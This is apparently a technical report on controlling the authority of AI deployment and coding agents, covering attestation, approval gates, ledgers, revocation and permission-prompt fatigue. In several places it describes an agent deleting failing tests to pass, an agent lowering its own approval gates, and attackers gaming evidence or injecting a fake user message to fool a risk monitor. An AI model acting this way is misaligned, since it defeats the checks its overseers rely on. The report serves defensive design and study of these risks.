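The coding agent is allowed to edit its repository, which contains the tests, so it could get a perfect test record by deleting the tests that fail. An agent told to make the tests pass may skip one without intending to deceive anyone, because that is the shortest way to do it.

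Zhang and Zhang conclude that whenever an agent can produce the evidence that unlocks more authority, the only limit that holds against an attacker is the grant's maximum. Suppose the grant starts at one deployment a day and rises to ten after the agent has logged 50 deployments as clean. An attacker who controls the agent can have it deploy 50 trivial changes, such as corrections to comments, and log each one as clean to get ten deployments a day. The lower starting limit delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, so anyone assessing the worst case has to assume ten a day from the beginning.

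To find the real limit under such a rule, the team can list what the agent may do now, add any authority it could gain with evidence it can produce, and repeat this until the list stops growing. Zhang and Zhang construct their bound as a closure of this kind. This bound is a deliberate overestimate, so it may include authority that no actual run of the agent would reach.

Evidence the agent produces itself is still useful. Most agents are not under attack most of the time, and an agent that keeps breaking its own tests probably shouldn't deploy more often. A rule based on the agent's record reduces the harm the team should expect on average, but it can't support a guarantee about the worst case.

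For a limit tighter than the ceiling, at least one piece of evidence must be something the agent can't bring about with its current authority. Zhang and Zhang mention an outside attestation, an evaluator under someone else's control, and a fresh human signature. Shajari adds protected logs, tests whose content the agent hasn't seen, and tests by people trying to make it fail. In the example, another team could rehearse the 50 deployments with releases it chose itself and keep its own record. An attacker who controls the agent would then have to get past that team too.

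For evidence to count as independent, Shajari requires only that the agent can't decide by itself that the evidence is good enough, or use it to grant itself more authority. This doesn't require a separate company or even a separate computer. The agent may still request more authority, and the evidence may come from its own behaviour, as long as someone else records and judges that behaviour. The new limit on the agent's authority is then only as reliable as whoever does the recording and judging. If another team approves the request after running the repository's own tests, without checking whether the agent has changed them, its approval adds no independent evidence.

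### A single score or separate conditions

An approver may have a long run of clean trials, a mediocre result from the injection tests and a rehearsal whose conditions partly match production. Adding these into a single trust score can let an excellent result make up for a failure elsewhere, even though no number of clean deployments makes an agent safe from injection.

Zabolotnii compares two rules for deciding whether an agent may act. The score rule adds up weighted risk signals and refuses the action if the total reaches a threshold. The other rule checks conditions separately and permits the action only if every applicable one is met. An unknown result counts as a failure, so skipping a test cannot help get an action approved.

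The weights and threshold come from a worked example in one vendor's documentation. The example multiplies three probabilities by weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, adds the results, and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, so it gets through. Another guide from the same vendor sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

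The study tests the rules on a coding agent that proposes to write a file. Zabolotnii constructed 87 faulty proposals and 87 matching harmless ones. In 63 of the faulty cases, the right response is to block the write, for example because the file would be saved outside the permitted folders or contains a disguised password. In the other 24, the agent silences or moves a test within the area where it may write, and the right response is to ask a human. Both rules use the same three detectors, each of which reports only whether it has found a problem. For comparison, a much simpler check uses only the stated file path and the format of the change.

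| Rule | Let through, of 63 cases to block | Let through, of 24 cases for human review | Refused, of 87 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conditions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, best settings found afterwards | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path and format check only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

With the vendor's settings, no single detector can stop a write, because the largest weight is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.6. The score rule blocked only 7 faulty writes, in which two detectors fired together for a total of 0.70.

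The best settings for the score removed the problem entirely, and Zabolotnii proves why. Suppose each detector gives only yes or no, and each is the only one to fire in at least one case. The score and the separate conditions then agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At such a threshold, one alarm is always enough for a refusal. At any higher threshold, the detector with the smallest weight can fire alone without causing a refusal. A score that works as well as separate conditions is therefore equivalent to them. Of the 114 combinations of weights and threshold in the study, 30 had this property.

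The zeros in the table overstate how well the detectors work, because Zabolotnii wrote both the cases and the detectors. In the first run, separate conditions let through 7 of the 24 review cases, and the table shows the results after improvements to the detectors. To get an independent measure, Zabolotnii had an AI model from another company write 124 new cases, 79 of them faulty. The model had the policy and a public description of the detectors, but not the detectors themselves or any earlier case.

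On the new cases, separate conditions and the best score let through the same 35 of the 79 faulty writes, while the vendor's settings let through 78. Some of the 35 arguably shouldn't count against the detectors, such as obviously fake passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose. Without these, the detectors missed 16 of the 62 faults they should have caught, or 26%. An approver's rule for combining the detectors' results can't catch a fault that no detector flags. The change from 0 to 35 also shows how much independent evidence can add.

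All of these cases are artificial, and the study doesn't measure how much refusals delay work or how much of reviewers' time they take. But the argument against scores doesn't depend on how common the cases are. When approvers check conditions separately, they also record which one failed, so the team knows what to fix. For the deployment agent, the approver might require a clean rehearsal, a rehearsal setup that still matches production, and an injection test run by people who wanted the agent to fail. If nobody has run the injection test, the approver refuses the request, even after 2,995 clean deployments.

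Scores are also easy to manipulate. Zabolotnii cites a research system that paused an agent's action whenever a language model rated its risk at 3 out of 10 or higher. When the researchers added a fake user message to the text the model was rating, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating fell below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs. A separate condition based on the same text would have the same weakness, so at least some conditions should depend on facts that the agent's text can't influence.

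### What an automatic check cannot guarantee

A team that frequently approves changes may want software to judge the evidence. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such software. In the paper's model, an agent proposes an updated version of itself, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects it. The gate could be a test suite or an AI reviewer, but it must always reach a decision. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

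No automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all possible updates. The proof imagines a perfect gate and then constructs an update that defeats it:

1. The present agent gives the wrong answer to some question, so any update that gives the right answer is an improvement.
2. The update contains a copy of the gate and a description of its own code. An old theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists.
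3. Before answering, the update runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts it, it gives the wrong answer. If the gate rejects it, it gives the right one.

The update is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and that the result is close to a theorem from 1953. It is also related to the 1976 result about leaking permissions.

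The obvious ways out don't work:

- The gate could search a list of proposals for one improvement, without judging them all. The same construction defeats it.
- A gate that makes random choices, and is wrong at most a third of the time, can't exist either. A slower program could simulate all its coin tosses and take the majority answer, which would make a perfect gate after all.
- Hiding the gate's code makes a bad update harder to find, but the bad update still exists. An agent that sees enough decisions can also learn to predict the gate.

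An approval gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything. It is more useful to accept an update only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it is better. This gate is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. That is usually an acceptable tradeoff when granting authority, because wrongly refusing a request only delays work, while wrongly approving one may destroy a database.

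These worst-case results don't imply that ordinary gates fail often or that agents can't improve. They also don't cover a gate that consults a human, because it is no longer a fully automatic program, though the human can also be wrong.

Limiting the tests restores the guarantees in a weaker form. Suppose the gate examines a fixed number of proposals, runs each for a fixed time, and scores only what happens within that time. Moser and colleagues show that this gate can find an improvement whenever one is on the list, and that it accepts only improvements. The trick with the copied gate fails because the gate takes longer to run than the time it allows each proposal, so a proposal that runs a copy of the gate can't finish in time.

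But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the agent gets worse. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks correctly but always too slowly for the test, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. If an update makes the agent fast enough on one task but breaks another, the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. Every update met the gate's standard, but the agent can no longer solve half the tasks, even though it never tried to cheat.

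A rehearsal misses the same kind of problem if the evaluators watch each deployment for only an hour. They would approve a series of changes that made deployments faster but caused the service to run out of memory after a day. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the routine tests short and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much larger time limit. Nobody knows how fast the true score can fall if the agent learns the schedule of the longer tests.

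### The two-gate rule

Repeated attempts are also a problem for software that repeatedly modifies itself and keeps the changes that score well, because some changes will score well by luck. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such a process can still learn reliably from limited data.

Whether a program's fit to past examples is evidence that it will predict new ones depends on capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a family of programs can fit. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible set of yes-or-no answers. For example, a straight line fits only a few arrangements of points, but a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any finite set of points, including random ones, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next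 point.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the versions it could turn into, taken together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because a system that can choose among infinitely many simple versions can fit anything.

They then propose a rule that accepts a change only if it passes two gates:

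1. Validation: on data not used for training, the new version's measured error is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which any measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the improvement the team insists on.
2. Capacity: the new version belongs to a family of programs that the team fixed beforehand, and the capacity of the whole family is below a set limit.

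The margin includes ε twice because the old version may be better than its measurement suggests, and the new one worse. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. If the old version had a measured error of 12%, the new one must have a measured error of 7% or less. Even if both measurements are off by the full 2 points in the unfavourable direction, the true error has fallen from 10% to at most 9%.

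The capacity limit keeps ε small enough to be useful. Apart from a constant factor, ε is the square root of (K + log(1/δ)) ÷ n, where K is the capacity limit, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of examples halves ε. Without a capacity limit, ε could grow indefinitely, and no measured improvement would prove anything.

With high probability, every change accepted under this rule reduces the true error by at least τ, so the process has to stop. If the true error starts at 20% and the best program in the family has an error of 10%, a τ of 1 percentage point allows at most ten changes.

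Unlike the trial-count calculation, the rule also lets the team test any number of changes on the same validation data without raising the threshold each time, because ε already covers every program in the family. This works only if the team fixed the family, the capacity limit and the thresholds before anyone looked at the data. If someone adjusts any of them because of the results, the team needs fresh data or a method for reusing the old data safely.

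The deployment team can't adopt the rule unchanged. It is valid only if the test data and future cases come independently from the same source, and an attacker or a busy sales day would break that condition. For a language model that can write and run its own programs, probably nobody can give a capacity limit low enough for the formula to yield a useful ε. The team can still follow the order of the steps by deciding, before the trials start, what may change about the agent and what result counts as a pass.

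The guarantee also depends on the gates staying unchanged. An agent that chooses whatever improves its score has a reason to lower the margin or raise the capacity limit, and every later change would then pass. Wang and colleagues point out that a second gate to protect the first would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this. In practice, they suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce them, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the same capacity limit.

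## Attesting which version was tested, and what its successors inherit

The 299 clean trials from the rehearsal are evidence only about the agent that was tested, which is a particular model with particular instructions and tools in a particular harness. If somebody swaps the model between the rehearsal and the first deployment, the team's test report covers a different agent from the one it deploys. Attestation lets the team check that the agent asking for a production credential is the one the evaluators tested, and notice later when this stops being true.

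### From a digest to a signed result

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different digest. Nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. The evaluators fingerprint a whole agent by computing a digest for each component, putting the digests in a fixed order and hashing the list.

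A digest alone proves little, since anyone can copy it. The evaluators therefore sign a statement containing the digest, the trial results and the conditions of the trials. Anyone with the evaluators' public key can check that they signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

The signed statement describes the agent in the rehearsal, and someone still has to find out which agent is running in production. RFC 9334, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), names the roles in such a check. Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, applies its framework to AI agents. For the deployment agent, the check would go like this:

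1. The attester is the machine that runs the agent. It measures the agent's components and sends the measurements as evidence.
2. The verifier compares the evidence with the digests that the evaluators signed, and issues a signed attestation result.
3. The relying party acts on the result. Here it is the enforcement point, which releases the production credential only if the digests match.

The evidence has to be fresh, or an agent modified this morning could send yesterday's measurements. The verifier can prevent this by including a new random number in each request, which the attester must sign together with the measurements. The result must also expire. In Aylward's design, the agent exchanges its evidence for a short-lived token that identifies its certified key and its installation. A chatbot has to renew the token once a day and a trading bot every five minutes. An altered agent can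 keep working until the next check, so the interval should depend on how much damage it could do in that time.

The agent must not control the system that measures it, because a modified agent could report the old digest. For medium-risk agents, Aylward requires certified hardware or a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that measures the code loaded into it and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. At this level, the hardware measures the small component that enforces policy, so it can confirm that this component is genuine without confirming which model the component is restricting.

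Aylward's draft expired on 30 July 2026. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and an individual's draft is not a standard. The IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

### What the team can and cannot measure

| Component | What to record | What the team can check if another company hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A digest of the weights, the numbers that training produced | Only the name and version label that the provider reports |
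| Instructions | The system prompt and any standing rules | Its own text, but not instructions the provider adds |
| Tools | The description, code and credentials of each tool | Its own tools in full, but only the description of a remote service |
| Memory | The stored notes, and the rules for adding to them | Everything it stores itself |
| Harness | The code, settings and software dependencies | Everything it runs itself |

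The model is the largest gap in attestation. A customer of a hosted model only exchanges text with the provider's computers and never has the weights, so it can't hash them. The team could rerun part of the rehearsal every morning and look for differences, which might reveal a change but couldn't rule one out. If the provider attests to the weights, the customer must still trust the provider or the hardware that signed the measurement.

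Memory is hard to measure for a different reason. It is supposed to change, so a digest of the agent's notes would be out of date after the next task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, avoid the problem by recording the policy for memory instead of its contents. Their prototype identifies an agent by eight fields, including this policy and the agent's code, skills and route to a model. None of these fields would change if someone planted a false instruction in the agent's memory.

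Even a complete measurement only identifies a system and does not show that it behaves well. An agent that habitually skips database backups can still pass attestation, which only checks that it is the same agent that was tested. The evidence about behaviour comes from the trials, and attestation stops the team from applying that evidence to the wrong agent.

### Tying a grant to a model

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a way to attach a grant to one version of a model. This is also an individual Internet-Draft, due to expire on 22 November 2026. Before the agent starts, the user signs a receipt that lists the permitted actions, the prohibitions, the time window and a digest of the instructions from the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent. An append-only log stores the receipt so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed.

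The receipt can include a model-state commitment:

measurement = SHA-256(model ID ‖ model version ‖ prompt digest ‖ settings digest ‖ receipt digest)

The symbol ‖ means the items are joined end to end. The receipt digest ties the measurement to one grant, so the operator can't reuse it for another. Taken literally, the formula appears circular, because the digest covers every field of the receipt, including the one that stores the measurement, so each value is needed to compute the other. An implementer would have to leave that field out of the digest.

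Just before the agent acts, the system computes the measurement again and blocks the action if the result differs. If the model ID, prompt or settings changed, the system treats this as a substitution by the operator and the block stands. If only the version label changed, the provider has probably updated the model without changing its name. The system then stops until the user approves the update, unless the operator has chosen in advance to treat such changes as substitutions too.

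The 299 trials provide no evidence about the new model, so the deployment team should repeat the rehearsal before anyone gives that approval.

The commitment has a serious weakness for hosted models because it hashes the model's labels, not its weights. If the provider changes the weights but keeps both labels, the measurement stays the same. Nelson recommends protected hardware for production use, but hardware that measures the same labels wouldn't detect the change either. An optional digest of the tools has a similar gap, since it covers their descriptions but not their code. Nelson also has the agent run the checks on its own receipt. A team that adopts the idea should move those checks to the enforcement point, where the agent can't skip them.

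Nelson is clear that the commitment does not show the model to be safe, aligned or even correctly configured.

### Approval by several evaluators

A signed test report is only as reliable as its signer, so a team may want several evaluators to agree before the agent gets a credential. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an agent has no lasting authority over high-stakes actions and gets a temporary credential for each one from a record that the evaluators have approved.

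He and Yu call this record a justification proof, though it isn't a mathematical proof. It has five parts: the proposed change, a snapshot of the relevant facts, the policies that apply, an assessment of the risk, and the most authority that approval could grant. For a request to shut down a cloud server, the snapshot would include the server's traffic, its owner and any open incident. The authority would cover shutting down that one server within five minutes, provided it had stopped serving traffic.

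Each evaluator receives the same record and approves, rejects or abstains. The decision then follows a fixed rule:

- If an evaluator with a veto rejects the request, or the number of rejections reaches a set limit, the system refuses it.
- If neither happens and enough evaluators approve, the system issues the credential.
- In every other case, it escalates the request.

Aylward proposes that a council of five AI reviewers examine changes to an agent. A change goes ahead automatically if three of them consider it low-risk, but goes to a human board if any one of them considers it high-risk. If three reviewers consider a change low-risk and the other two consider it high-risk, both instructions apply, so such a rule is worth writing out exactly.

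He and Yu's prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds, which check factors such as policy, dependencies between services and the predicted effects of a change. A high-risk request needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator. They tested the prototype on 10,000 artificial requests, 2,400 of them unsafe, and it refused or escalated every unsafe one. A simpler system that checked policy but kept the agent's standing credentials allowed 336 of the unsafe requests. The prototype took an average of 58 milliseconds per decision, a delay that hardly matters for a deployment.

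They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With a single evaluator, 61 of 200 requests with malformed evaluations would have gone ahead. Without the temporary credentials, all 300 attempts to use an approval for something else succeeded. These results show that the parts work as designed against the faults He and Yu chose, but not how the system would handle a fault nobody had thought of.

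The deployment team could use this design under its 90-day grant. Each release would get its own credential, valid for a few minutes and for only one version of the orders service. The principal would still decide only once, but an attacker who stole a credential could make one deployment instead of 900.

### When several signatures count as one

Requiring several approvals helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes. Suppose each of five evaluators wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, and a request needs three approvals. If their mistakes are independent, about 0.9% of bad requests get through. If all five always make the same mistakes, 10% get through, as with a single evaluator. If half of each evaluator's mistakes come from a blind spot that all five share, about 5.1% get through, six times as many as with independent evaluators.

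He and Yu warn that evaluators sharing a data source or a blind spot protect less than the same number of independent evaluators would. Their own design is open to this objection, because one component prepares the record that every evaluator reads. If that component's snapshot shows no traffic on a server that customers are using, all seven evaluators get the same false information.

An attacker who controls all the evaluators doesn't need to rely on shared mistakes. Someone who can start one AI reviewer can start five, give each its own name and key, and collect five signatures. Zhu and Wang therefore look at which party controls each evaluator, which they call its control root. Evaluators with the same control root can't fill more than one independent place, and an evaluator that shares a control root with whoever proposed the change can't fill any.

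The deployment team might have three AI reviewers in its own cloud account examine the rehearsal results. Their signatures don't count as independent approvals, because the same team wrote the proposal. A separate team ran the rehearsal, and its signature counts as one independent approval if it holds its own key and the deployment team can't change the instructions given to that team's reviewers.

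Zhu and Wang's rule depends on an accurate register of who controls whom, and it can't detect a secret agreement between two companies. Evaluators under separate control can also make the same mistakes, since two unrelated companies may build theirs on the same model. A careful team would ask who could order an evaluator to approve and what could cause several evaluators to make the same mistake.

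### Changes that a grant survives

The strictest way to use a digest is to end the grant whenever anything changes. This would catch every swapped component, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would also stop all deployments. Zhang and Zhang instead propose a transition envelope, which is a list of the kinds of change that leave the grant in force. The principal fixes this list when issuing the grant. If any other kind of change occurs, the enforcement point suspends the grant before the next protected action.

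The suspension applies even if that action is within the ceiling. The ceiling limits what anyone using the grant can do, and the envelope determines whether this agent may still use it. If a replacement model requests one ordinary deployment, the request is within the ceiling, but nobody has approved that model.

Zhang and Zhang identify six classes of change that can make a grant out of date. The table applies them to the deployment agent, with a possible rule for each.

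| Class | Example | Why the grant may be out of date | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider replaces the model, or someone edits the instructions | The agent may choose its actions differently | Suspend for a new model; allow reviewed corrections to wording |
| Capability | The deployment tool gains network access or a new credential | The same action may have wider effects | Suspend until someone has worked out the new effects |
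| Delegation | The agent hands releases to a sub-agent | A system that nobody evaluated would be acting | Refuse, since the grant excludes sub-agents |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from testing a version to deploying it | The next action is harder to undo | Allow after an engineer has reviewed the version |
| Trust context | Text from a bug report becomes a lasting note in memory | An outsider may influence every later task | Record the source; review the note before the next deployment |
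| Enforcement | Someone turns off logging or loosens the approval rule | A safeguard that the approver relied on is gone | Suspend until someone outside the agent's control restores it |

The classes overlap. For example, a planted note that the agent treats as a rule changes both the trust context and the control state. Zhang and Zhang intend the list as a reminder of what to check, and the response depends on the grant.

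Attestation can't detect all of these changes. Moving an agent from testing to deployment doesn't change any digest, and changing the code behind a remote tool may not either. The enforcement point therefore has to check what the agent is about to do as well as which agent it is.

Small changes can also add up, which Aylward lists among the threats to an approval system. Under an envelope, each of 50 corrections to the instructions might belong to a permitted class, yet together they could produce an agent that the evaluators wouldn't recognise. The team could add a limit to the envelope, for example by requiring a new rehearsal after ten changes or 30 days, whichever comes first.

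Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often an envelope would suspend agents after harmless changes. If such suspensions were common, teams would probably widen their envelopes until they permitted almost anything.

### Two copies, two budgets

An agent that is copied rather than replaced has several successors. Zhang and Zhang leave open how such a group should share authority, and Zhu and Wang address the problem with an example. An agent with a budget of 100 units produces two successors, both with harmless changes. A check that looks at each one separately finds nothing wrong, so each inherits the full budget. Together they can now spend 200 units, even though no single step broke a rule and nobody decided to double the budget.

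The remedy is to divide authority among successors instead of copying it. A ledger outside the agents records what they have spent and enforces this condition:

amount already spent + budgets of all active successors ≤ original grant

If the original agent has used 25 of its 100 units, its successors share at most 75. The original agent also has to stop when they start, or it could keep using the same 75 units.

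The deployment agent's grant allows 900 deployments in total and ten in any 24 hours. Suppose an engineer starts a second copy to handle urgent fixes after the first has made 300 deployments. If each copy inherits what remains, each can make 600 more, bringing the total to 1,500. The combined daily limit also rises from ten to 20. To stay within the grant, the team might split the remaining 600 deployments, giving the main copy 400 at up to six a day and the urgent copy 200 at up to four a day.

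Zhu and Wang's prototype wouldn't allow this division, because it never lets two active copies hold the same permission. Only one copy could deploy the orders service, while the other might edit and test. This restriction is sensible here because two copies deploying to the same service could overwrite each other's releases.

Simply replacing one agent with another carries similar risks. If the system activates the new agent first and crashes before retiring the old one, both can deploy. If it retires the old one first, a crash can leave no agent able to deploy or to roll back a bad version. Zhu and Wang make the handoff a single transaction, so after a crash the ledger shows the state either before or after the handoff. While the system prepares the handoff, the old agent can't start new actions that count against the budget, because it could use up budget the successor is about to receive.

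Zhu and Wang's budgets only run down, but a limit of ten deployments in 24 hours refills. The deployment team therefore needs the ledger to carry over recent deployments as well as the total. Otherwise the old agent could deploy ten times in the morning and its successor ten more times that afternoon.

### Rolling back and revoking

When a new version of the agent performs badly, the team will want to restore the old one. The restored files are identical to the originals, so they have the same digest. If the ledger identified agents by digest alone, the restored version would match the old record, with its old approval and perhaps a full budget of 900 deployments. A team, or an agent with access to its own backups, could then refill the budget by restoring an earlier version.

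Zhu and Wang prevent this by separating the agent's files from its authority. Each time an agent is updated, copied or restored, the ledger gives the new version its own number and records its parent. A restored version needs a new approval and gets only the unused part of the allowance. If the deployment agent had used 300 deployments before the rollback, its restored predecessor would have at most 600.

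Revoking a grant is harder when the agent has successors. Suppose someone discovers a planted instruction in the memory of version 3. Versions 4 and 5 may have inherited it, and a copy of version 4 may be on a machine that is switched off. The team can't reach that copy, and it will still hold its old approval when the machine restarts.

In Zhu and Wang's design, each version's record contains a mark for every one of its ancestors. Revoking version 3 adds its mark to a permanent list. The enforcement point checks this list before every protected action and refuses any agent with a listed ancestor. If the forgotten copy of version 4 becomes active months later, its first attempt to deploy will fail. Retiring version 3 in an ordinary replacement, without revoking it, leaves its successors free to work.

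If the team wants to keep a cleaned copy of version 5, the principal has to issue a new grant, with new evidence, and can do so only when no agent under the old grant is still active. The team can't delete version 3 from the family tree instead, and the list of revoked ancestors stays in force.

These controls don't reverse past deployments, and they work only for copies recorded in the ledger and actions that pass through the enforcement point. An engineer who copies the agent and a production key to a laptop creates a successor that the ledger can't stop.

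### How far Zhu and Wang tested the design

Zhu and Wang prove that their rules conserve authority if ten assumptions hold, including complete mediation, a complete record of descendants and reliable authentication. They also built a prototype and tested it on 32 cases. Twenty-four cases cover changes to six parts of an agent, such as its code or its memory policy. For each part, one change is a harmless rewrite, one reduces the agent's authority, one expands it and one weakens the controls. The other eight cases involve successors, for example a copied budget or a version restored with its old approval. The prototype should allow 14 of the 32 cases and refuse 18.

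The prototype decided all 32 cases correctly, both when it received commands directly and when it received them as messages, for a total of 64 runs. Zhu and Wang compared it with four simpler rules.

| Rule | Cases decided correctly, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Accept any agent whose session is still valid | 14 |
| Refuse any agent that has changed at all | 18 |
| Revoke authority along chains of delegation | 23 |
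| Check each successor separately against the ceiling | 29 |
| The full design | 32 |

The perfect score is unsurprising, since Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the prototype and the simplified versions of its rivals. The score of 29 for checking each successor separately is more informative, because that method is much easier than keeping a ledger of the whole family and failed only three cases: the copied budget and two in which authority passed down a line of descendants. An organisation that runs one agent, never copies it and retires each version properly may not need much more. An organisation that starts new copies every day does, because budgets would routinely be copied.

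In a separate test, Zhu and Wang interrupted a handoff at 16 points, and exactly one agent was active after each restart. They also connected the prototype to two public systems for self-modifying agents. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Zhu and Wang used it to make a single edit they had written in advance, and did not run its full cycle of self-modification.

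The prototype doesn't verify signatures or callers' identities. It takes the register of control roots as given, and it can't handle an agent that combines two lines of descent. The tests show that the bookkeeping works, but a real deployment would also depend on the parts that Zhu and Wang assumed.

### Failures that outlive the version that caused them

A ledger can limit what successors may do, but it doesn't keep a faulty successor from replacing its predecessor. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how faults survive when AI models repeatedly edit a program to make it run more efficiently. Each program decided whether to carry out requests and began as a correct version that checked permission every time.

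In a typical improvement, the edited program stored each permission and checked it again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. This took less computation and passed every test. The researchers then added a rule under which a permission could depend on another grant further up the chain. Someone could now withdraw the upstream grant without changing the token's version number, and the edited program would continue to act on a permission that no longer existed. The original program still worked correctly because it checked the permission every time.

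The researchers ran 48 such histories with search software that keeps an archive of programs and their scores. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed in first place through all 100 rounds of editing, even though the archive always contained a correct one. The unsafe program had earned its high score before the rule changed, and nobody had tested it again. When they used current tests to choose from the same archives, they got a correct program in all 48 cases. New combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in six of the 48, so the current tests also had gaps.

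In a related experiment with 72 histories, 22 unsafe programs remained in use when the researchers rechecked only the starting program for the next edit. When they instead rechecked the program about to run, none remained in use, as judged by the original tests.

Faults also survived when the tests worked. In 14 cases, the running program and both proposed replacements failed. A rule that kept the current program whenever all the replacements were rejected left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while a rule that restored the original program left it running in none. The deployment team could easily make the same mistake. An evaluator who rejects version 6 may think the process has worked, while version 5, which has the same fault, remains in use.

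Restoring an earlier version can also be unsafe. Some programs that had passed the old tests failed once the permission rule changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore restore an earlier version only if it passes the current tests, and pause execution if none does. The version of the deployment agent that was reliable in March may omit a database check that the service has required since May.

The starting point for repairs also matters. After six rounds of repair on the same 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe when the edits started from the faulty code, compared with one when they started from the original. The advantage of starting from the original varied between models and was largest for one of the weaker editors.

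In the main experiment, programs under full testing ended up correct and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. But the tasks were small and artificial, and they started with a correct program. A team whose first version already has a fault can't use it as a safe fallback.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a legal counterpart to the transition envelope. Before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3, a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change.

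Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. As with a transition envelope, someone has to decide in advance which changes the original approval will cover.

The two lists serve different purposes, however. The Act addresses whether a product still meets its requirements, not which credentials the product holds. A new production key might greatly increase the damage a system could do without changing its compliance or intended purpose. The Act also relies on assessments and documents, whereas an enforcement point can suspend a grant before the system's next action.

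The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that deploys an online shop's orders service probably falls into neither group. If the same company let the agent rank job applicants, it would change the agent's purpose to one that the Act lists as high-risk, even if every digest stayed the same.

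## Deciding who approves

Once the deployment team has written its proposal and another team has signed a report on the rehearsal, someone has to read both and decide whether to grant the permission. With coding agents, users have mostly made this decision themselves, by answering a prompt each time the agent tries to do something risky. Vendors have begun to have software decide instead, largely because people approve almost everything.

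An organisation can choose among four kinds of approver, or combine them.

| Approver | What it sees | What it costs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user at a prompt | One command or a short description, plus what the user remembers of the task | Constant interruptions | The user stops reading, or can't tell what the command will do |
| A second person | The written request and its evidence | Delay, and a colleague's time | The colleague trusts the requester, or knows too little about the work |
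| A fixed rule | Facts a program can compare, such as a service name, a count or a date | Almost nothing to run, but effort to write and maintain | It allows harm that its author didn't foresee, and refuses reasonable exceptions |
| A separate AI model | Whatever its designers pass to it, often the user's messages and the agent's actions | Some computing for each action, and some wrongful refusals | It misjudges what the user agreed to, or an attacker deceives it |

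### What people do at a permission prompt

Claude Code originally asked its users for approval before running a command or changing a file. When Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared in March 2026, users were accepting 93% of these prompts, and by August they were accepting 97%. But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

A controlled experiment that Anthropic reported in August is better evidence of how carefully users review requests than the 97% approval rate or the rejected plans. Even a careful reviewer would approve most commands, because most are harmless, and a user may reject a plan just to get a different feature.

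A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

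The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check blocked a steady share throughout. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it on purpose.

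Fatigue explains only part of the result, however. Even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

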